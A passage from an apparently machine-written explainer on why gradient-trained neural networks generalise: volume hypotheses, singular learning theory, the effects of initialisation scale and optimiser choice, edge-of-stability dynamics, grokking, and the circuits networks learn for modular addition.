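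4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue until f is almost 1.

If the current estimate is that settings with 70% test accuracy are a thousand times as common as settings with 75%, the walk accepts every proposed move from 70% to 75% but only one in a thousand proposed moves back. It can therefore measure how common settings are even when they are far too rare for guess and check to find. To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks on overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. They also considered only networks with at most five training errors. Their longest run took 645 hours.

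Among the settings that fit all the training images, the counts peaked sharply at one test accuracy. A random draw from these settings would almost always score close to the peak, so Pakman and colleagues compared that accuracy with SGD's. For their base model on MNIST, random sampling scored 28.5% and SGD 55.9% with 30 training images. With 600, the scores were 75.0% and 81.7%. The table gives SGD's lead in percentage points for all the models, including those trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

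| Dataset and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's lead shrank a great deal between 30 and 300 images in all six cases. From 300 to 600 images it rose slightly in three of them, but by less than SGD's scores varied between runs. The results make it plausible that the earlier studies disagreed because of their data, but they don't show that the lead would disappear with more images.

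The size of gradient descent's lead also depends on the optimiser and how it is measured. With the base model and 600 MNIST images, gradient descent on the full training set scored 88.5%, which is 13.5 points above random sampling. The difference in points has to shrink as both methods approach 100%. Random sampling made about 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and about 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4.

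Unlike ordinary networks, networks with ±1 weights need a modified form of gradient descent and have no initial weight scale to choose. That scale was the source of Peleg and Hein's dispute with the original study. Pakman and colleagues don't claim that their networks model large-scale training. They also regard large volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation, because how well a network generalises depends on the target, which has no effect on the function prior.

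A typical low-loss network can differ from a trained one even when both give the right answers. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared the two kinds using networks that had already learned modular arithmetic, which it then made memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled by volume kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, dropped to about 75%.

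### Singular learning theory

The volume of the low-loss region depends on how low the loss has to be, which changes with the amount of data. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, gives a formula for the trade-off between loss and volume.

The Bayesian posterior gives weights w a density proportional to their starting density times e^(−nL(w)), where n is the number of examples and L(w) is the average loss per example. In a region whose lowest loss is L, the factor e^(−nL(w)) is comparable to e^(−nL) for weights with a loss within about 1/n of L, and far smaller for weights with a much higher loss. The region's share of the posterior is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) times the volume of weights with a loss within about 1/n of L.

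For small c, the volume of weight space where the loss is within c of its minimum shrinks like c^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If there is one weight w and the loss is w², the weights within this margin lie between −√c and √c, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss has positive curvature at the minimum in all N directions, λ is N/2.

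Setting c = 1/n gives a volume of about n^(−λ). The region's share of the posterior is then about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this is

nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest value dominates. Suppose one solution has loss L = 0.010 and λ = 20, and another has L = 0.012 and λ = 5.

| Examples n | L = 0.010, λ = 20 | L = 0.012, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 148 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 284 | 166 |
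| 85,000 | 1,077 | 1,077 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,276 | 12,069 |

The second solution has the higher posterior probability until about n = 85,000, where the first solution's advantage in loss, 0.002n, overtakes its complexity penalty, 15 log n. The switch is abrupt, with odds of about 11,000 to 1 for the second solution at 80,000 examples and about 7,000 to 1 for the first at 90,000. The formula leaves out constants, which could move the switching point. Marty and colleagues' compression theory has the same structure, except that its complexity penalty is fixed, while this one grows slowly with n.

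### Is SGD close enough to a Bayesian sampler?

The formula describes a posterior, and n is the number of examples, not training steps. The formula would describe training only if SGD reached solutions with the same probabilities as sampling from that posterior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think this is probably false for real networks.

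Gradient flow and the Bayesian posterior can spread the weights very differently, even on a simple bowl-shaped loss. Suppose the loss is ten times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, and the starting weights are equally spread in both. Gradient flow multiplies the spread by e^(−t) in the shallow direction and by e^(−10t) in the steep one. At t = 1, the weights are about 8,100 times as spread out in the shallow direction as in the steep one. In the posterior, once the data outweigh the starting distribution, the ratio is only √10, or about 3.2.

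Adding equally strong random noise in every direction at each step would eventually make the ratio match the posterior, but for a deep network this would take an unrealistic number of steps. The noise in ordinary SGD is stronger in steep directions, so it doesn't lead to the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer the weaker hypothesis that training ends up in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to its volume, even if it doesn't match the posterior within that region.

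The evidence for a link between singular learning theory and SGD is indirect. Mingard and colleagues' experiments suggest that SGD and the posterior favour the same functions on clean image data. Researchers have also estimated λ for networks trained in the ordinary way, and Scherlis and Belrose report that the values stay below N/2, as the theory predicts when some directions are flat. This supports the theory's description of the loss near trained weights, but it doesn't show that SGD trades λ against loss at the rate in the formula. Testing that would require varying n and checking whether trained networks switch solutions at the same n as the posterior.

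### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

λ describes how fast the volume shrinks near a minimum, but not how large it is. Scherlis and Belrose developed a method to estimate the volume itself for a network that someone has already trained. They define its neighbourhood by moving away from the trained weights in a straight line until the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions reaches 0.01 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The local volume is the probability that random starting weights fall inside this neighbourhood.

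The basic procedure picks random directions, finds the distance r to the boundary in each, and averages r^N, where N is the number of weights. Scherlis and Belrose also weight each distance by the starting distribution, because moving in some directions does not change the output, which would otherwise make the volume infinite.

With millions of weights, the few directions in which the region extends furthest dominate the average. With 3.4 million weights, a direction in which it extends 1% further than in another contributes about 10^14,700 times as much. Random sampling almost always misses the directions that matter most, so the basic procedure greatly underestimates the volume. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using statistics that the optimiser Adam already collects during training to find them, and correct for the extra sampling. The resulting estimates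 are much larger and unlikely to be large overestimates, but nobody knows how far they still are from the true volume.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 zeros per weight. This estimate covers only one neighbourhood, not the copies with reordered neurons. Including them would make little difference, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has only about 10^2,568 orderings.

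Every trained network is extremely improbable under random sampling, so the absolute size of a network's local volume is little evidence for or against the volume hypothesis. Comparing networks is more useful. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR10, and also trained one of them to do badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse. At the end of training it had a smaller local volume than the normal network, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

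For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume became the smaller of the two at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on the poison set began to differ from its performance on ordinary test images. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra objective first slowed learning and later caused overfitting. In both the image classifiers and the language model, local volume tended to fall during training, because a network that has learned more needs more precise weights.

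The experiment shows that a network that generalises badly can occupy less volume, but not that SGD avoids such networks because of their volume. In this case, the changed loss pushed SGD towards such a network. Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct test, which would estimate the volume of starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour. That volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, so researchers could compare it with the volume of the trained network's neighbourhood.

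## How much do starting weights, step size and optimiser change the result?

Peleg and Hein found that when SGD starts from a network that already fits the training data, it usually improves the network's test accuracy. But in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) constructed starting weights from which SGD reaches a network that fits the training data perfectly but generalises badly.

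### Starting from memorised random labels

Liu and colleagues made several copies of each training image, blanked out some of the pixels and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these copies, then trained it from those weights on the original images with their true labels. Finding these starting weights requires the training images but not their true labels.

On CIFAR10, a ResNet18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) reached 84.8% test accuracy from an ordinary random start and 56.0% from the random-label start. Training accuracy was 100% in both cases. Other networks and datasets showed the same effect, with test accuracy falling by up to 40 points on a version of the task with 100 classes.

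Three common additions to SGD repaired the damage. Data augmentation randomly crops and flips the training images. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. Momentum carries part of each step into the next. The table gives ResNet18's test accuracy on CIFAR10.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
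| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| L2 penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation makes simple solutions easier to find and preferable once found. This explanation fits momentum less well, because momentum doesn't penalise complicated functions. With their momentum setting, a steady gradient moves the weights about ten times as far as in plain SGD, so larger steps may partly explain why momentum helps. They accept that an unusually large learning rate might also let plain SGD escape.

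Plain SGD moved the weights from the random-label start by only about 0.2 times the length of the final weight vector. With all three additions, the distance was 12.4 times that length. The starting vector must therefore have been at least 11.4 times as long as the final one, so most of the movement came from the weights shrinking.

### Lazy and rich training

An ordinary random start contains no memorised labels, but the size of its weights can still affect which function training finds. An example is the earlier network with inputs of 1 and 2 and a target of 2, where the strength of each input is now p² − q², and p and q both start at α. The output starts at zero, however large α is.

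Under gradient flow, p grows by the same factor by which q shrinks. For an input x, p = αe^(cx) and q = αe^(−cx), where c is the same for both inputs and grows until the output is correct. The strength of that input is then

α²(e^(2cx) − e^(−2cx))

| Starting size α | Strength of first input | Strength of second input | Growth of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 22% |
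| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | about 10-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 | about 100-fold |

All four networks fit the example. From large weights, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared strengths, which uses both inputs. From small weights, it finds a solution that barely uses the first input, as in the earlier example.

Training from large weights is an example of the lazy regime. The weights barely move, so the change in the output is close to a sum over weights,

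Σⱼ (change in weight j) · gⱼ(x)

where gⱼ(x) is the rate at which the output on x changes with weight j at the start of training. The functions gⱼ act as a fixed list of features, and training only chooses how much of each to use. Theorists summarise the list in the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x)gⱼ(x′), which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. Lazy networks therefore have the limits of linear methods, which gain nothing from the easier terms of a staircase target. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves.

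### Composing rules or memorising pairs

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in transformers. Each input contains a number followed by two symbols. Each symbol stands for one of four operations, labelled here as A (add 5), B (add 1), C (subtract 2) and D (subtract 8). The network must apply both operations, so AB turns 30 into 36.

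Fourteen of the sixteen possible pairs followed this rule in training. The labels for CD subtracted 6 instead of 10, and DC never appeared. A network that composes the two operations should subtract 10 for DC, while one that treats DC like CD should subtract 6.

The starting weights had a standard deviation of d^(−γ) for a layer with d inputs. For 400 inputs, this is 0.05 when γ = 0.5 and 0.015 when γ = 0.7. Transformers with small starting weights subtracted 10, and those with larger weights subtracted 6. Deep transformers with still larger weights did badly even on their training pairs. A GPT-2 model showed the same trend.

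The two kinds of network also worked differently inside. In two-layer transformers with small starting weights, the first layer combined the number with each operation separately, and the second layer merged the results. With larger weights, the first layer merged the two operations, so CD and DC had similar representations, and the network brought in the number afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small weights favour the solution that needs the least growth. Composing the operations requires learning only four of them, plus the exception for CD, whereas treating each unordered pair as a unit requires learning ten pairs.

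They describe the first solution as reasoning and the second as memorising, but the answers alone don't justify these labels. Additions and subtractions give the same result in either order, so a learner could reasonably infer from the training data that DC should match CD. The networks' internal representations are stronger evidence. Composing networks represented inputs with the same answer by nearly parallel vectors, while the other networks gave them dissimilar vectors and had to map each one to the answer separately.

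The researchers also ran tests on COGS, a language dataset with new combinations of familiar parts. With 20,000 training examples, both settings scored over 99% on ordinary test sentences, but small starting weights with strong weight decay did clearly better on the new combinations. The settings differed in both weight decay and starting scale, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) again found that small starting weights and strong weight decay favour rules, but notes that they may weaken memorisation. That would matter for language models, which have to store many facts that follow no rule. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) also uses experiments and theory to link small starting weights to a bias towards reasoning tasks.

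### How long the starting scale matters

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this effect remains after training in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They define initialisation memory as the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy when only the scale of the starting weights varies. Their main experiment trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR10, with five optimisers, five batch sizes, ten random seeds and 25 scales, the largest 25 times the smallest.

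With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, plain SGD exceeded 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The full gap was 26.5 points for SGD and 4.3 for Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. It was 4.7 for AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam, and 4.0 for Muon, a newer optimiser described below.

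SGD's gap was still about 26 points after 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, although this check used a single seed. The gap closed with a standard tuned recipe that combined a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, an L2 penalty and augmentation. SGD then scored 94.2% from both the smallest and the largest starting weights. Das and colleagues tested this recipe only at those two extremes, so they would have missed a dip in between.

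To explain these differences, they use a network with two weights that computes uvx. Gradient flow never changes D = u² − v², so the final weights still depend on the starting ones. Ordinary gradient descent takes steps of finite size. If x² = 1 and r is the target minus the output, the new weights are u + ηrv and v + ηru, and the new value of D is

(1 − η²r²) · D

With η = 0.001 and r = 1, D shrinks by one part in a million per step. In minibatch training, random error keeps r from settling at zero, and its average square is proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ and so shrinks D by a fraction of about 2ηλ. Adam scales the two steps separately, which lets D change in proportion to η. Over K steps, the accumulated effects are therefore on the order of:

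- Kη²/b for the noise in SGD
- Kηλ for weight decay
- Kη for Adam and similar methods

For the low-learning-rate runs with batches of 128, Kη²/b was about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which is why training longer hardly helped. The next table tests the formula for weight decay against the paper's results for SGD with an L2 penalty. The calculation treats the learning rate as constant, although the rate fell during training, and most rows come from one seed.

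| Batch size | Learning rate η | Penalty λ | Kηλ | Gap in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 points |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 points |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 points |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3.75 | 6.6 points |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 points |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 2.8 points |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 7.5 | 0.4 points |

The formula gets the order roughly right, and two quite different settings with the same Kηλ of 0.94 have similar gaps. The explanation of Adam is less complete, because a quantity can change quickly without shrinking. If Adam moved u and v by equal amounts, D would change but u − v would stay fixed, so the weights would still depend on their starting values.

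Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation accumulated during training, not from the function prior of random networks. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's weighted sums to a standard spread. In the layers where it applies, multiplying the starting weights by 25 doesn't change the function the network computes, so the function prior stays almost the same. But it makes the gradient 25 times smaller and the weights 25 times larger, so each step changes the weights 625 times less relative to their size. Large weights may therefore hurt by making training lazy, and weight decay would undo this by shrinking them.

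### The stability limit

The learning rate also limits where training can settle. Near a minimum at w = 0, the loss along one direction is about ½hw², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so one step of full-batch gradient descent gives

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

The error shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, where η is the step size and h is the curvature. This requires h < 2/η. When there are many weights, the minimum is stable only if the curvature in the most sharply curved direction is below 2/η.

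The two-weight network shows how this selects among solutions. With a target of 1, its loss is ½(1 − uv)², and every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum. The largest curvature at a minimum is u² + v², which is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 16 when u = 4 and v = 0.25.

| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Error multiplier at (1, 1) | Error multiplier at (4, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 | −0.61 |
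| 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | −2.21 |

If training starts at u = 4 and v = 0.26, a learning rate of 0.1 takes it to the nearby minimum. At 0.2, the output overshoots by more each time, through

1.04, 0.91, 1.20, 0.57, 1.95, −1.07, 5.11, −4.77, 0.86

and then approaches 1. The large errors have reduced the size of D by the formula above, and the weights settle near 0.73 and 1.38, where the curvature is about 2.4.

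Larger networks behave in a related way. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that under full-batch training the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained in *Self-Stabilization* that training doesn't diverge because oscillation along the direction of largest curvature pushes the weights towards regions of lower curvature, much as it does in the two-weight example. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived smooth equations for the average path through these oscillations. In minibatch SGD, noise usually keeps the curvature below 2/η.

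The limit applies directly to weights and only indirectly to functions. In the example, both minima compute the same function, so the larger step changed the weights but not what the network computes. A learning rate prevents gradient descent from settling stably on a function only if the loss is too sharply curved at every setting of the weights that computes it. Parity on long inputs may be such a function for transformers, since Hahn and Rofin proved that its solutions are fragile, although they measured fragility by random changes to the weights.

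### Different optimisers, different solutions

Even a model with no hidden layer can reach different solutions under different optimisers. Suppose it computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, both strengths start at zero, and the example again has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and a target of 2. Gradient descent moves a₂ twice as fast as a₁ and stops at a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.8. An optimiser that moves both by equal amounts, as Adam does on its first step, stops with both at about 0.67.

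Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. In their view, an optimiser also limits which functions an architecture can learn in practice, so researchers could choose one to get the kind of solution they want. Choosing an optimiser this way is especially useful for a pretrained model, whose architecture is already fixed.

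Pascanu and colleagues illustrate the argument with small networks that learned three tasks in sequence, each using handwritten digits with their pixels rearranged in a different way. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. The networks started from the same weights, but the one trained with Shampoo lost less accuracy on earlier tasks, and its hidden activity occupied fewer dimensions. They suggest that SGD overshoots and corrects itself, which spreads information over more dimensions than necessary. The results fit this explanation, but other differences between the optimisers could also explain them.

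The optimiser Muon, which developers used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, changes the order in which a network learns. It treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a set of independent patterns, as in the singular value decomposition, and gives them all the same strength. If the gradient has two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, both have strength 1 in Muon's step.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared Muon's training dynamics with those of gradient descent. In the earlier two-mode linear network, gradient descent learned the mode of strength 4 first and stayed on a plateau before learning the other. Under a simplified Muon, the weights for both modes grow at the same constant rate. Each mode's strength is a product of two weights, so it grows like t². The weaker mode is fully learned at t = 1, when the stronger one is only a quarter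 learned, and the stronger one is fully learned at t = 2. Training avoids the saddles, but it also skips the stage at which the network uses only one mode.

Skipping that stage can prevent a network from finding structure that several tasks share. One experiment used a linear network with seven types of input and seven types of output, connected through a shared hidden layer. The same simple rule linked every input type to every output type, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct answers on the other 35 combinations, but the simplified Muon network largely failed on them, and its hidden layer had a much higher rank.

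In a second experiment, two-layer transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The researchers then tested them on steps of −2. The transformer trained with SGD handled these almost as well as steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did badly. SGD's solution relied mainly on one attention head, while Muon's used both heads more evenly. Presenting the data in a helpful order was not enough for Muon to handle steps of −2, but making the weights learn in sequence was, which supports the learning-order explanation.

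SGD's preference for strong features helps only when those features are useful. In a third experiment, each image of a digit had one added pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied more on the digit's shape than Muon did. When the pixel was bright, SGD relied on it, and Muon did better on images without it. SGD showed the same weakness in Shah and colleagues' networks, which ignored every feature except the simplest.

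These results can be reconciled with the finding that Muon is much less sensitive than SGD to the starting scale. Learning one feature at a time depends on small starting weights, and in Das and colleagues' experiments plain SGD also did well from small weights and performed poorly mainly from large ones.

The results on rank are harder to reconcile. Without its running averages, Shampoo takes the same step as simplified Muon. But the Shampoo network had lower-dimensional activity than the SGD network, while simplified Muon produced a hidden layer of higher rank. The studies used different tasks and measured different things, so we can't generalise from either result to this whole family of optimisers. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test large language models, and they note that nobody yet knows how to train at that scale with plain SGD.

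## Do networks trained on the same task arrive at the same algorithm?

Networks that learn the same function can differ in how they compute it. Researchers have studied this most closely for modular addition, where a network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The modulus p is usually prime. With p = 31, the answer for 17 and 20 is 6, because 37 = 31 + 6.

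There are only 31² = 961 such pairs, and researchers train on some of them and test on the others. A lookup table with one entry per training pair would fit the training data perfectly and do no better than guessing on the rest. Low training loss doesn't rule out such a table, because the networks in these experiments are large enough to store one.

### Adding numbers as angles

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer solved the task. It treated the numbers like hours on a clock face:

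1. Turn each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. With p = 31 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 11.6° apart, so 17 is at 197.4° and 20 is at 232.3°.
2. Add the angles, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The sum here is 429.7°, which is the same direction as 69.7°, the angle of 6. The remainder comes out right because a full turn changes nothing.
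3. Score every candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others.

With a single frequency, the right answer wins by very little. At k = 1, the score of 6 is 1 and the score of 7 is 0.98. Networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies. For 17 + 20 and the frequencies 1, 5 and 12, some of the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 12 | Sum |
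|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.53 | −0.76 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 1.80 |
| 15 | −0.25 | −0.95 | −0.99 | −2.20 |

Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle. The neighbours of 6 are 5 and 7 when k = 1, but 0 and 12 when k = 5. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency therefore tends to score badly at another. The closest wrong candidates in this example, 1 and 11, are 1.2 behind instead of 0.02.

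### Grokking and weight decay

Networks usually memorise the training pairs before they find this solution. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on 60% of the pairs for p = 31, using Adam and weight decay. The networks fitted every training pair within 100 passes through the data, but took 1,250 to 1,500 passes to reach 95% accuracy on the other pairs. This delay is called grokking, which researchers first reported in 2022 on tasks of this kind.

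Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. As Sager and colleagues summarise it, the circuit that generalises is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger outputs for the same weight norm (the overall size of the weights), so weight decay favours it. Suppose that, at equal norm, a memorising circuit scores the right answer 4 higher than the others and a Fourier circuit scores it 8 higher. Shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the Fourier circuit then lowers the training loss without raising the penalty on large weights. If the memorising circuit forms faster, it dominates early and the Fourier circuit gradually replaces it. The Fourier circuit is plausibly more efficient because it uses the same weights for every pair, while a memorised table needs separate storage for each.

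Some of Sager and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained the same network with several methods, four of which only ever memorised. At the end of training, the networks trained with these four methods still had large weights in directions that don't affect the outputs on the training pairs. By the paper's measure, the average size of these weights was 26 to 135, compared with 5.3 to 8.5 for the methods that grokked, where weight decay had apparently cleared these directions. But the measure didn't predict which runs of a single method would grok, so it doesn't fully explain the outcome.

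*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) lists several rival explanations, including a shift from lazy to rich training and the slow shrinking of large starting weights. These may be different descriptions of the same process.

### Features that change while the loss is flat

During the delay, a network can keep learning while its training loss barely changes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on 768 of the 961 pairs for p = 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a window they had fixed in advance, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same steps, accuracy on the other 193 pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

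The two can happen together because the loss measures confidence as well as correctness. A network classifies a pair correctly when the right answer has the highest output. The loss in these runs stayed near 1.5, which means the network typically gave the right answer a probability of about 22%, compared with 3% for guessing at random among 31 answers. Many different weight settings give that average loss, and training can move between them.

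Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also measured how much of the hidden neurons' variation depended only on a + b. This share rose from about 2% to 12%. At intervals, they fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activity, using only the training pairs. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on the unseen pairs at step 6,500 in every run, more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. The hidden layer therefore became useful well before the network's own output layer used it effectively. Barak and colleagues found similar hidden progress on parities, but in their case the network had not yet fitted its training data.

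A loss this flat may be uncommon in ordinary training. The experiments used a simplified variant of Muon that takes steps of fixed length, however small the gradient, so the weights keep changing even when the loss is flat. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained deeper networks with a more ordinary normalised gradient, the networks still generalised, but their loss fell at the same time. The paper also proves that features and accuracy can improve while the loss stays nearly constant, but only from specially constructed starting weights.

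### The Clock and the Pizza

Adding angles by the formula in step 2 requires multiplying cosines and sines of the two inputs. An attention layer can multiply because its attention weights depend on the input, but ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues therefore compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value, using p = 59. Both learned the task perfectly. They concluded that the standard transformer added angles, which they named the Clock algorithm, and that the other used a different method, which they named the Pizza.

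The Pizza starts from the same points on a circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 17 and 20 with p = 31 and k = 1, the average lies at 214.8°, halfway between them. Doubling this angle gives 429.7°, as before. For 1 and 5, which also add up to 6, the average lies at 34.8°, on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer have averages on a single line through the centre, so the network has to recognise the line and ignore which side of the centre the average is on.

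Absolute values do this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The left-hand side is the same for t and the opposite direction. A similar expression gives sin 2t. The circuits in trained networks use this idea with more terms.

The average of two points lies closer to the centre the further apart they are, and this distance multiplies the score:

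|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The Pizza algorithm therefore works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For 0 and 15 with p = 31, the first factor is only 0.05 at k = 1, but it is 0.82 at k = 12, so a second frequency can compensate. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of their Pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network scored 91.4% and the Clock network 100%.

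Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. The first, distance irrelevance, is how much the output for the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The second is how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. This similarity was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network.

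Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixes of normal and constant attention to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza and those with mostly normal attention learned the Clock, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers, which favour the Pizza, more than it strengthens attention.

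Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In other networks, the numbers lay along lines or looping curves. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces such curves, so some of these networks may have used the same kinds of waves in a less tidy arrangement. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

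### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025 dispute that these networks use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

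A prime has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can do something similar. With p = 31, a neuron tuned to frequency k = 5 might respond most strongly when the answer is 6 and slightly less when it is 0 or 12. The response keeps falling with each further step of 6 in either direction, and reaches zero about a quarter of the way round the circle. This narrows the answer to roughly half of the 31 numbers. Neurons tuned to other frequencies narrow it to different halves, and the right answer is the one number that is in all of them.

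McCracken and colleagues proved that few frequencies are needed. If a network with modulus n uses m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > 2 ln(n/(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough when n = 59, and eight are enough when n = 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically with n, as the theorem suggests it could.

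They tested MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In most training set-ups, the network stayed accurate when they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66, for which the sets are exact. This supports the comparison with the theorem. However, the template covers both the Clock and the Pizza, because it doesn't specify how a neuron combines a and b, which is where the two differ.

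Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined that step. In the first layer after attention, a neuron's input is close to

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

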